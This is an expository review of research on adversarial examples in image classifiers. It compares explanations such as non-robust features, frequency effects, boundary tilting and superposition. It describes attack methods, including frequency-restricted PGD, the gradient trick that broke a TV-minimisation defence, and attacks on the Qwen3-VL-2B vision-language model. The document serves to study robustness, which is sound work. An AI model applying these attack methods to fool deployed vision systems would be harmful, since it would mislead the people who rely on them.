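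Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues took the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to the perturbation and broke it down by frequency. For standard CIFAR-10 models, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies. For standard models trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further.

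They found the same pattern with another type of network and with $\ell_2$ attacks. It also persisted when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, so image size alone doesn't explain the difference. Their frequency maps show which frequencies are stronger but not by how much, because they adjusted the maps' contrast (histogram equalisation).

### Do models use fine detail?

Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that networks use high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. (The 2020 study is by Zifan Wang.) They split CIFAR-10 photographs into a low-frequency part, containing frequencies within a radius $r$ of zero, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. They show eight photographs that a network classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone but incorrectly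 from the low-frequency part, even though the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original to people.

In such a case, the low-frequency part is itself an adversarial example. A network that labels the photograph correctly can't be robust there if the budget is large enough to remove the fine detail. This may take more than the usual 8 levels, though, and the eight photographs were chosen to illustrate the point.

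Haohan Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on ordinary photographs.

| Radius $r$ | Accuracy after training on the low-frequency part | Accuracy after training on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

These networks did little better than guessing, which would give 10 per cent, but this may be because they had never seen the coarse content of the test photographs. Yin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1 per cent, one network reached over 50 per cent accuracy from fine detail that people could hardly see. Another reached over 30 per cent from images that looked like simple blobs of colour. Both coarse and fine patterns therefore contain a lot of information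 about the label.

A network that can use both coarse and fine patterns might still ignore the fine ones. To check, Zifan Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the class score fell, which they call occluded frequency. The lowest frequency mattered most in every network, but the standard network also relied on middle and high frequencies. Adversarially trained networks relied on those much less.

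Maiya and colleagues repeated the measurement on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, where standard networks already relied mainly on low frequencies. They also trained networks on images with some frequencies missing. Removing 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. Standard networks use fine detail, but they depend on it less in larger photographs than findings from CIFAR-10 suggest.

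The 2020 study also compared the two kinds of rebuilt images that Ilyas and colleagues introduced. Images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network differed from their starting images mostly at low frequencies, while those rebuilt from a standard network differed mostly at middle frequencies. So even on CIFAR-10, the features that only the standard network uses don't seem to be mainly at the highest frequencies.

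### When fine detail misleads

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that fine patterns can also cause mistakes on unattacked photographs. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks were right on 33,071 images, only the standard one was right on another 5,002, and only the adversarially trained one was right on another 2,140. They call these 2,140 images jammed because they think fine patterns drowned out the useful evidence.

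With all frequencies beyond a radius of 50 removed, the standard network classified 31.8 per cent of the jammed images correctly. The network was wrong on all the jammed images by definition, so no change to them could lower its score. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that fine detail caused the errors.

In another experiment, cropping 2 per cent from the edge of each image and resizing it moved 738 images (34 per cent) out of the jammed group and 873 others into it. Some of the 738 left because the adversarially trained network was now wrong, so this percentage isn't exactly comparable with the filter's. Still, a slight crop seems to help about as much as removing the fine detail, so many of these images may be borderline cases. The filter corrected about 680 jammed images but caused errors on about 4,900 that both networks had classified correctly.

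Zhang and colleagues then combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network assigned the jammed image's wrong label to the combined image in only 0.17 per cent of cases. The effect of the fine patterns therefore depends on the coarse structure of the original image. Adversarial perturbations can behave differently, since an attacker can compute a universal perturbation that works on many images.

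### A perfectly smooth non-robust feature

A simple dataset shows that a non-robust feature can be perfectly smooth. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Each pixel value is $0.05y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel value predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all the values has a mean of $0.05y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

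An attacker now adds $-0.1y$ to every pixel. This shift is a tenth the size of the noise in a single pixel, but it moves the mean of the pixel average from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$, and accuracy falls to 0.3 per cent. The perturbation is constant across the image, so its total variation is zero and all its energy is at frequency zero.

When scaled to a variance of one, the average has a usefulness of 0.94, and the attack changes this to $-0.94$. The average is therefore a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, and no smoothness penalty can stop an attacker from reversing it.

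Now suppose the pixels form a checkerboard, with a mean of $+0.05y$ on the white squares and $-0.05y$ on the black ones. A classifier that subtracts the black squares from the white ones is also right 99.7 per cent of the time. The attacker needs changes of the same size as before, but they form a checkerboard, which has the highest possible TV. A blur that averages out the checkerboard would stop this attack, but it would also remove the only information about the label and reduce accuracy to 50 per cent.

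In these examples, the frequency of the perturbation depends on which frequencies in the data carry information about the label. This agrees with the difference Maiya and colleagues found between datasets. The examples show that smooth non-robust features can exist, but not how common they are in real photographs, which are much more complicated.

### Attacks restricted to one part of the spectrum

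Without using a gradient-based attack, Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies models are vulnerable to. They added a wave of a single frequency and fixed norm to each image and recorded the errors, then repeated this for other frequencies. Standard networks were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. On ImageNet, some waves reduced accuracy to less than 10 per cent while leaving the content recognisable to people.

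Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Its accuracy on images with artificial fog, a mostly low-frequency change, was 73 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the standard network.

These waves weren't optimised to fool the network. Yin and colleagues predicted that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would easily find errors there, but they didn't test this. Maiya and colleagues did, with a modified version of PGD:

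1. Compute the input gradient and take its cosine transform.
2. Set every component outside the chosen frequencies to zero.
3. Transform the result back and use it for an ordinary PGD step.

The attacks had a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, higher-frequency attacks were more successful against standard networks, but lower-frequency attacks were more successful against adversarially trained ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made networks more robust at every frequency, and the pattern did not reverse. The claim that adversarial training moves a network's weakness from high to low frequencies therefore applies mainly to CIFAR-10.

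The sign step added some energy outside the chosen frequencies to their $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so high frequencies could have slightly strengthened a "low-frequency" attack. Their $\ell_2$ update doesn't have this problem. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's low-frequency attacks on defended models and the heavily blurred perturbations of *SmoothFool* also make it unlikely that this leakage explains the results.

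### Training against one frequency at a time

Maiya and colleagues also trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at a single frequency. The networks resisted attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies resisted attacks over a narrower range.

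In another experiment, they gradually shifted the training perturbations from high to low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, this made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply when low frequencies had 90 per cent of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply. If models were vulnerable only at high frequencies, training on low ones shouldn't have helped on any of these datasets.

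Training on perturbations in a frequency band doesn't protect a network against everything in that band. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that matched the average spectrum of fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. The spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up, so the noise can match it and still differ from real fog. Maiya and colleagues got better results against low-frequency attacks because they trained on the same kind of perturbations they later tested.

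### A test on a vision-language model

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, extended these tests to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images. They attacked it on 400 multiple-choice questions, with a budget of 8 levels. After each PGD step, they removed the part of the perturbation outside the chosen frequencies.

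| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PGD | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low-frequency PGD | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High-frequency PGD | 82.3% | 94.8% |

A flip is a change in the model's answer. Flips are more common than successes, so a success presumably requires more than a changed answer. The attacks perform about equally well on both measures. With 400 questions, each success rate is uncertain by about 4 points, so the 3.3-point gap between the low- and high-frequency attacks could be due to chance.

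Wani and colleagues also report that random noise of between 1 and 16 levels changed about half the model's answers, whether the noise used low frequencies, high frequencies or both. This rate is surprisingly high, because shifting the image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed only 6 per cent of the answers in their main experiment, and Gaussian noise changed only 3 per cent on a different set of 100 images. If random noise could change half the answers in the attack experiment, a flip rate of 95 per cent is less impressive.

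Similar success rates also don't show that the model is equally vulnerable in both parts of the spectrum. At 8 levels, even the unrestricted attack did no better than the restricted ones, so the budget may have been large enough to hide any difference. A better comparison would measure the smallest budget at which each attack works. The result does show that high-frequency changes aren't needed to fool this model.

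### Removing fine detail as a defence

If a model were vulnerable only to high-frequency perturbations, removing high frequencies from the input should make it robust. The TV minimisation defence of Guo, Rana and colleagues, which rebuilds a smoother image from a random half of the pixels, partly follows this reasoning. In 2017, it stopped many attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke this defence a year later in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The rebuilding step is random and has no useful gradient, so ordinary PGD fails. They ran the defence normally when computing the network's output, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works because the rebuilt image is close to the original. They also averaged the gradient over many random choices of pixels. Their attack reduced the defended network's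 accuracy to zero.

This was another case of gradient masking. The network receives only TV-minimised images, so the attack's effect must have survived the smoothing. But this doesn't prove that the surviving changes were low-frequency, because TV minimisation preserves sharp edges.

JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail, has a similar history as a defence. Yin and colleagues explain that we shouldn't expect it to withstand an attacker who knows about it, because standard networks are also sensitive to changes at frequencies that compression keeps.

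### Smoothing inside the network

Haohan Wang and colleagues tried smoothing the network itself. They noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters in their first layer, which Chen and colleagues also found for some architectures. They then smoothed the filters of trained networks directly by adding a multiple $\rho$ of the eight neighbouring weights to each weight:

$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)} w_{h,k}.$$

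At the border of the filter, they repeat the outermost values. With $\rho = 1$, a 3 by 3 filter of all ones becomes all nines, while a checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ with positive corners becomes all ones. Smooth patterns in the filter therefore become much stronger than rough ones.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget of about 8 levels | PGD, budget of about 23 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
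| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard, smoothed with $\rho = 1$ | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed with $\rho = 1$ | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing the standard network's filters lowered clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised accuracy under attack at 8 levels by only 8.3 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less and raised accuracy under attack by 40 points. Smooth filters may therefore result from adversarial training but contribute little to robustness by themselves. Wang and colleagues also conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters don't always make a network robust.

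The smoothed networks did better at the larger budget, where adversarial training had mostly stopped working. But accuracies of 8 to 13 per cent are close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so this is not useful protection.

BlurNet, a 2019 defence for traffic-sign classifiers by Raju and Lipasti, instead smooths the output of the network's first layer. One version adds a TV penalty on that output during training. They report that it cut the success rate of a sticker attack from 90 to 20 per cent, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. This is a better result, but the attack changes only part of a sign and adds strong edges there, so a defence that works against it could still fail against a faint, smooth change to the whole image.

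### What a successful smooth attack shows about causes

A successful attack that uses only low frequencies proves that the model is vulnerable at low frequencies. It doesn't show that ordinary attacks exploit the same weakness, or that the model has separate weaknesses at low and high frequencies.

Combining the two example datasets shows why. Suppose the white squares have a mean of $0.1y$ and the black squares a mean of 0. This pattern of means is the sum of a constant pattern of $0.05y$ and a checkerboard of the same strength. The best classifier averages the white squares and ignores the black ones, and is right more than 99.99% of the time.

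An attacker can add $-0.2y$ to every pixel, or add a checkerboard that changes the white squares by $-0.2y$ and the black ones by $+0.2y$. The first perturbation is low-frequency and the second is high-frequency, but both reduce accuracy to less than 0.01 per cent. Both work because the classifier's only feature depends on the white squares alone, which the two perturbations change by the same amount. The attack with the smallest Euclidean length changes only the white squares, so half its energy is at frequency zero and half is at the checkerboard's frequency. Its spectrum doesn't show that either half alone could be enough with a larger budget.

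Blurring the input can make this classifier easier to attack. Without a blur, a constant shift of $-0.1y$ reduces its accuracy to 50 per cent. If a blur removes the checkerboard, the best remaining classifier averages all the pixels, and the same shift reduces accuracy to 0.3 per cent.

Success under a TV penalty is weaker evidence about frequency than success under a strict frequency limit, because a blocky perturbation still has high frequencies at its edges. A failed smooth attack is also hard to interpret, because the penalty may have been too strong, the budget too small or the search too short.

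Neither kind of attack shows whether the model has learned something true about the data. The constant shift in the example datasets reverses a real difference between the classes, but a smooth perturbation of a real network might exploit a response that the network learned by chance.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by running the relabelled training test with perturbations restricted to low frequencies. If a new network trained on these images could classify ordinary photographs, the smooth perturbations would have to contain real information about the classes. The test would need shifted targets to rule out leakage from robust features such as an object's overall colour.

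## Which other explanations compete, and how do they fare?

A perturbation can fool a network without containing any real information about the target class. It might exploit the way a network adds up many small changes, a badly placed decision boundary, or an accident of one training run. Only some of these explanations are compatible with the non-robust feature account.

### Many small changes in a linear model

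The first guess was that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are highly non-linear. Szegedy's group suggested that these examples might form tiny pockets spread throughout the space of images, like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued almost the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

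Consider a linear model whose score is $w^\top x$. The attacker moves each of the $n$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have an average absolute size of $m$, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon m n.$$

With 150,528 values, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, each value adds only 0.00007, but the total is 10.5. If the attacker picked the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n} = 388$, or about 0.03. So a model can withstand random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

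Deep networks aren't linear, but many of their components behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a single step along the sign of the gradient to be enough to fool a network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, such a step caused an error rate of 89.4 per cent, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6 per cent. The errors also filled long unbroken stretches along the attack direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

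The linear explanation also covers transfer. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples computed for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. For a much less linear network, the figure was 54.3 per cent, so linearity seems to explain much of the agreement, but not all.

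Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the model's ordinary score also grows with $n$, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to that score. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels wide and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and fooling either one on 99 per cent of the digits required changing the pixels by about 0.16 (root mean square).

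One constructed linear problem had no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned to use only the right half, so a perturbation that reached the decision boundary turned that half visibly grey.

High dimension is therefore not sufficient, but it lets an accurate classifier depend on weaker signals. In the earlier dataset, every pixel carries the same faint signal plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. An accuracy of 99.7 per cent requires a signal of about $2.75/\sqrt{n}$ per pixel, which is 0.275 for 100 pixels, 0.05 for 3,072 and 0.007 for 150,528. An attacker only has to outweigh that signal. Tanay and Griffin's experiment doesn't test this possibility, because enlarging a digit adds pixels but no independent evidence about its class.

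*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks divide the space of images into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. An image and its attacked version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random directions. This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation. A weaker version is still possible, because the slope may change only slightly between regions.

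### Boundaries that tilt where the data hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy a thin part of the space of possible images. Training determines where the classifier's boundary crosses that part, but has little effect on the boundary's angle in directions where the data hardly vary. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies very close to the data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

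Suppose the first coordinate is near $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + kx_2$ has its boundary at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

from the point $(1, 0)$. With $k = 0$ the distance is 1, and with $k = 10$ it is 0.1. The second coordinate then adds noise of only 0.1 to the score, which rarely changes a label. An attacker now needs a tenth of the perturbation, and accuracy on clean data gives almost no sign of the problem.

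Tanay and Griffin measure a classifier's vulnerability by its angle to a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights kept this angle small and minimised vulnerability. With a very weak penalty, the classifier overfitted and its boundary tilted away from the simple classifier's.

It is unclear how far this carries over to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin themselves point out that perturbations for linear digit classifiers are coarse and plainly visible, while the well-known ones for the deep network GoogLeNet are faint and mostly high-frequency. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the idea to deep networks, proposing that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep the gradient closer to realistic changes in the image. This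 conjecture would fit Helland and VanHoudnos's recognisable perturbations.

The tilted example resembles the Gaussian one that Ilyas and colleagues used, since both classifiers give a large weight to a coordinate with low variance, but the classes differ along that coordinate only in their example. Relabelled training would distinguish the two cases. A new classifier trained on relabelled, perturbed points from the tilted example could learn to use the second coordinate, but it would then do no better than chance on ordinary data.

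### Vulnerability that no classifier can avoid

Another possibility is that any classifier with some errors must have adversarial examples, because in high dimensions nearly every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The Gaussian case has an exact statement. If images follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of them, the share within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an error is at least

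$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1 per cent, at least half of all images are within 2.33 of an error, and 99 per cent are within 4.65. In 3,072 dimensions a typical image has a length of about 55, so 4.65 is a change of about 8 per cent. Better accuracy helps only slowly. With an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the guarantee for half the images is still 3.72.

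Engstrom and colleagues accept several papers' proofs that concentration of measure can cause adversarial examples, and they count these examples among the "bugs" that their own explanation doesn't cover. The concentration argument applies to every classifier, however it was trained.

The guarantee is weaker for photographs because they vary far more in some directions than in others. If the largest standard deviation in any direction is $s$, the guaranteed distance for half the images becomes $2.33s$. Suppose the average brightness of small photographs has a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $s$ is at least $0.12 \times \sqrt{3072} = 6.65$, and the guaranteed distance is at least 15.5. Ilyas and colleagues attacked such photographs with a budget of 0.5. The Gaussian theorem doesn't rule out a robust classifier at that budget, although photographs aren't Gaussian and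 a bound for their true distribution could be tighter. Adversarial training also makes networks much more robust on the same data, so standard models are more vulnerable than they have to be.

### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can deliberately find perturbations that fool one network and almost no other. He trained ten extra networks with the same architecture as the target network $f$ but different random starting weights. At each PGD step, the attack lowers the sum

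$$L(f, x_t, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x_t, y).$$

The first term makes $f$ predict the target class. The second keeps the ten other networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, on the correct class $y$.

Suppose the target score of $f$ depends on a pattern that all the networks use and on a quirk that only $f$ has. The first term strengthens both. The second term pushes the shared pattern back towards the correct class, while the ten networks' own quirks largely average out. If those quirks are unrelated and equally strong, the length of their average is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32 per cent, of the length of each one. The perturbation therefore builds up mostly along the quirk of $f$.

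Nakkiran then ran the relabelled training test with shifted targets on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8 levels and the $\ell_2$ budget was 2.5.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Correct label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
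| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Training on relabelled images fails with his attack because a quirk of $f$ doesn't help classify ordinary photographs. The new network relies on the visible object instead, so it mostly gives the shifted label.

Even with ordinary $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with a small $\ell_2$ budget, so how much a network relies on the perturbation rather than the object depends on the attack.

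Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile pattern for a network to learn. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent have the wrong label. Pixel values run from $-1$ to $+1$, and a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

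Engstrom and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They saw the failure of relabelled training as further evidence for their view that perturbations transfer when they contain useful features.

### How common are these errors in ordinary attacks?

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to isolate model-specific errors. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often they occur in ordinary PGD. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged the copies' predicted probabilities, written $\tilde f$. For each successful attack they computed

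$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x), \tilde f(x+\delta)\right)}{\rho}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the class the attack produced. A score near 1 means the attack changes the copies' outputs as much as moving between two real classes would. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change, which Crawford and colleagues interpret as a sign of a flaw in the attacked network alone.

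The measurement was repeated on networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still give a low loss after a small worst-case change to those weights. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Budget, in levels | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
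|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With a budget of 1 level, most successful attacks on the standard network barely affect the copies, but at 8 levels almost all successful attacks affect the copies too. So the same attack algorithm seems to find mostly model-specific errors with a small budget and mostly shared patterns with a large one.

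SAM appears to remove the model-specific errors selectively. If we count every image that a network gets wrong at 1 level as a successful attack, low-scoring attacks fall from about 22 to 6 per cent of all images, while the others rise slightly, from about 12 to 15 per cent. Crawford and colleagues also found that the smallest change that manipulates the shared patterns was about 3 levels for both the standard and the SAM networks, compared with 13 after adversarial training.

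All of this assumes that independently trained copies reveal features of the data. To support this assumption, Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's relabelled test and got 7.8 per cent with shifted targets, compared with 33.4 per cent for ordinary PGD. They also applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the perturbed images. Images with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95 per cent of the time, while 86 per cent of those with non-transferring perturbations went back to the original label.

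But four copies with the same architecture, data and training method could share a flaw, which would count as a feature of the data, while a useful pattern that only one copy learned would count as a flaw. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail when training runs differ a lot, and that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum.

The score can also miss a real effect when the copies are very confident. If their probability for the correct class falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, with the rest on one other class, the distance is only about 0.06, even though the odds of a mistake have risen tenfold. Small perturbations are the most likely to produce such partial shifts, so the 64.3 per cent figure may be too high. The 23.1 per cent share scoring below 0.01 is a safer estimate of how many attacks did not affect the copies.

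### Are adversarial examples mostly features?

The "mostly features" view rests on the finding that a new network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations can learn to recognise ordinary photographs. This is hard to explain if the perturbations only exploit flaws. Perturbations with no useful content also exist, but Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to produce them. If attacks use features by default, features are probably the more important cause of adversarial examples.

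Crawford and colleagues' results support the non-robust feature account at a budget of 8 levels but weaken it at 1 level, where ordinary PGD seems to find many model-specific errors without any extra term. Transfer between networks doesn't settle the question, because networks that learn the same task in the same way may share mistakes as well as useful patterns. Engstrom and colleagues reply that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and others exploit model errors. This fits the evidence better than attributing all of them to one cause, and the balance between the two depends on the budget.

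### Do the features survive a different training objective?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They rebuilt images from standard and adversarially trained networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on them with four objectives. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three don't use labels:

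- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, this ratio for the non-robust images was 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion training. For the robust images, it was 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion training. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four training objectives was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robust ones.

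Perturbations also transferred well between supervised models with three different architectures, but poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

However, this test can easily miss faint patterns. Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise strongly rewards representing the visible object, which in the non-robust images is unrelated to the label, but does little to reward representing a faint pattern that matters only for the label. Failing the test therefore shows that these objectives don't pick up the pattern. The pattern could still predict the label in ordinary photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful".

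Li and colleagues also found that training on robust images isn't enough to make a network robust. Under a strong attack with a budget of 4 levels, a network trained on them in the ordinary way was 3.5 per cent accurate, and one trained on them with contrastive learning was 0.2 per cent accurate. They suggest that some of the vulnerability comes from the model and that better data can't remove it.

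Crawford and colleagues instead think that networks trained on robust images fail because they relearn non-robust features. If model-specific errors were the cause, most successful attacks on these networks should have low scores. At 8 levels, only 9.6 per cent scored below 0.10, which supports their view. They argue that ordinary training can't prevent this relearning, because robust features contain non-robust ones.

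### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Superposition is a more recent explanation, from research on the internal workings of networks. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 features at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap. Each feature then interferes with the reading of the others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together so that it adds up.

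Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions. If $c_{ij}$ is the overlap between features $i$ and $j$, then $\sum_j c_{ij}^2 = 100/20 = 5$, including feature $i$'s overlap of 1 with itself. An attacker who spreads a change of fixed size over all the features in the best proportions can move one feature's reading $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ times as much as by changing that feature alone. This gain is modest for one layer but could compound over several.

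Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, and they varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation.

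Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, to versions of ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. PGD inputs activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last layer as clean images did.

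The reconstruction result is indirect evidence. An autoencoder would also do better on a network that has fewer features, whether or not they overlap. Inputs far from the training data might also activate more features for reasons mostly unrelated to interference.

Elimadi (2026) connects this work with non-robust features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. In the same kind of toy network, adversarial training caused some features to be dropped, which left fewer to pack into the same space. To find out which ones, Elimadi made 30 features strong (scale 6) and 70 weak (scale 0.2), and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard networks kept every feature at the two highest levels.

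The design makes this outcome very likely. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, about three strong features are active at once and the input has a length of nearly 10. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length, or about 1, so the attack can easily exceed an active weak feature's value of 0.19. These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, so the weak features aren't "useful" in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. The experiment gives a plausible mechanism that still needs testing on real image classifiers.

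Superposition alone struggles to explain why relabelled training works. If an attack raises the "cat" score by activating unrelated features that overlap with "cat" in one network, a new network trained on the perturbed images will associate those features with cats and do badly on real cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations combine useful parts of the network, but the features have to be useful for predicting the target class, not just for some other purpose. Interference could amplify real evidence for "cat", in which case superposition would complement non-robust features rather than replace them.

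### What each explanation implies for smooth perturbations

None of these works derives a prediction about smoothness penalties, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Explanation | Inferred effect of smoothing the perturbation | Comparison with existing results |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | The attack weakens in proportion to the share of the gradient that is fine-grained | Fits the first-order calculations and the longer perturbations in *SmoothFool* |
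| Boundary tilting | The attack weakens a lot, because photographs vary least in fine detail | Fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet |
| Concentration of measure | None, because the theorem doesn't specify the direction of the nearest error | Smoothing experiments can't test it |
| Model-specific errors | Transfer improves if the errors are finer than the patterns networks share | Fits most transfer results, though not all ways of smoothing help |
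| Shortcuts of one training objective | Transfer between objectives improves if all objectives learn coarse patterns | Li and colleagues didn't test smooth perturbations |
| Superposition | The attack weakens gradually, because fewer features are left to combine | Fits, but so do several other explanations |
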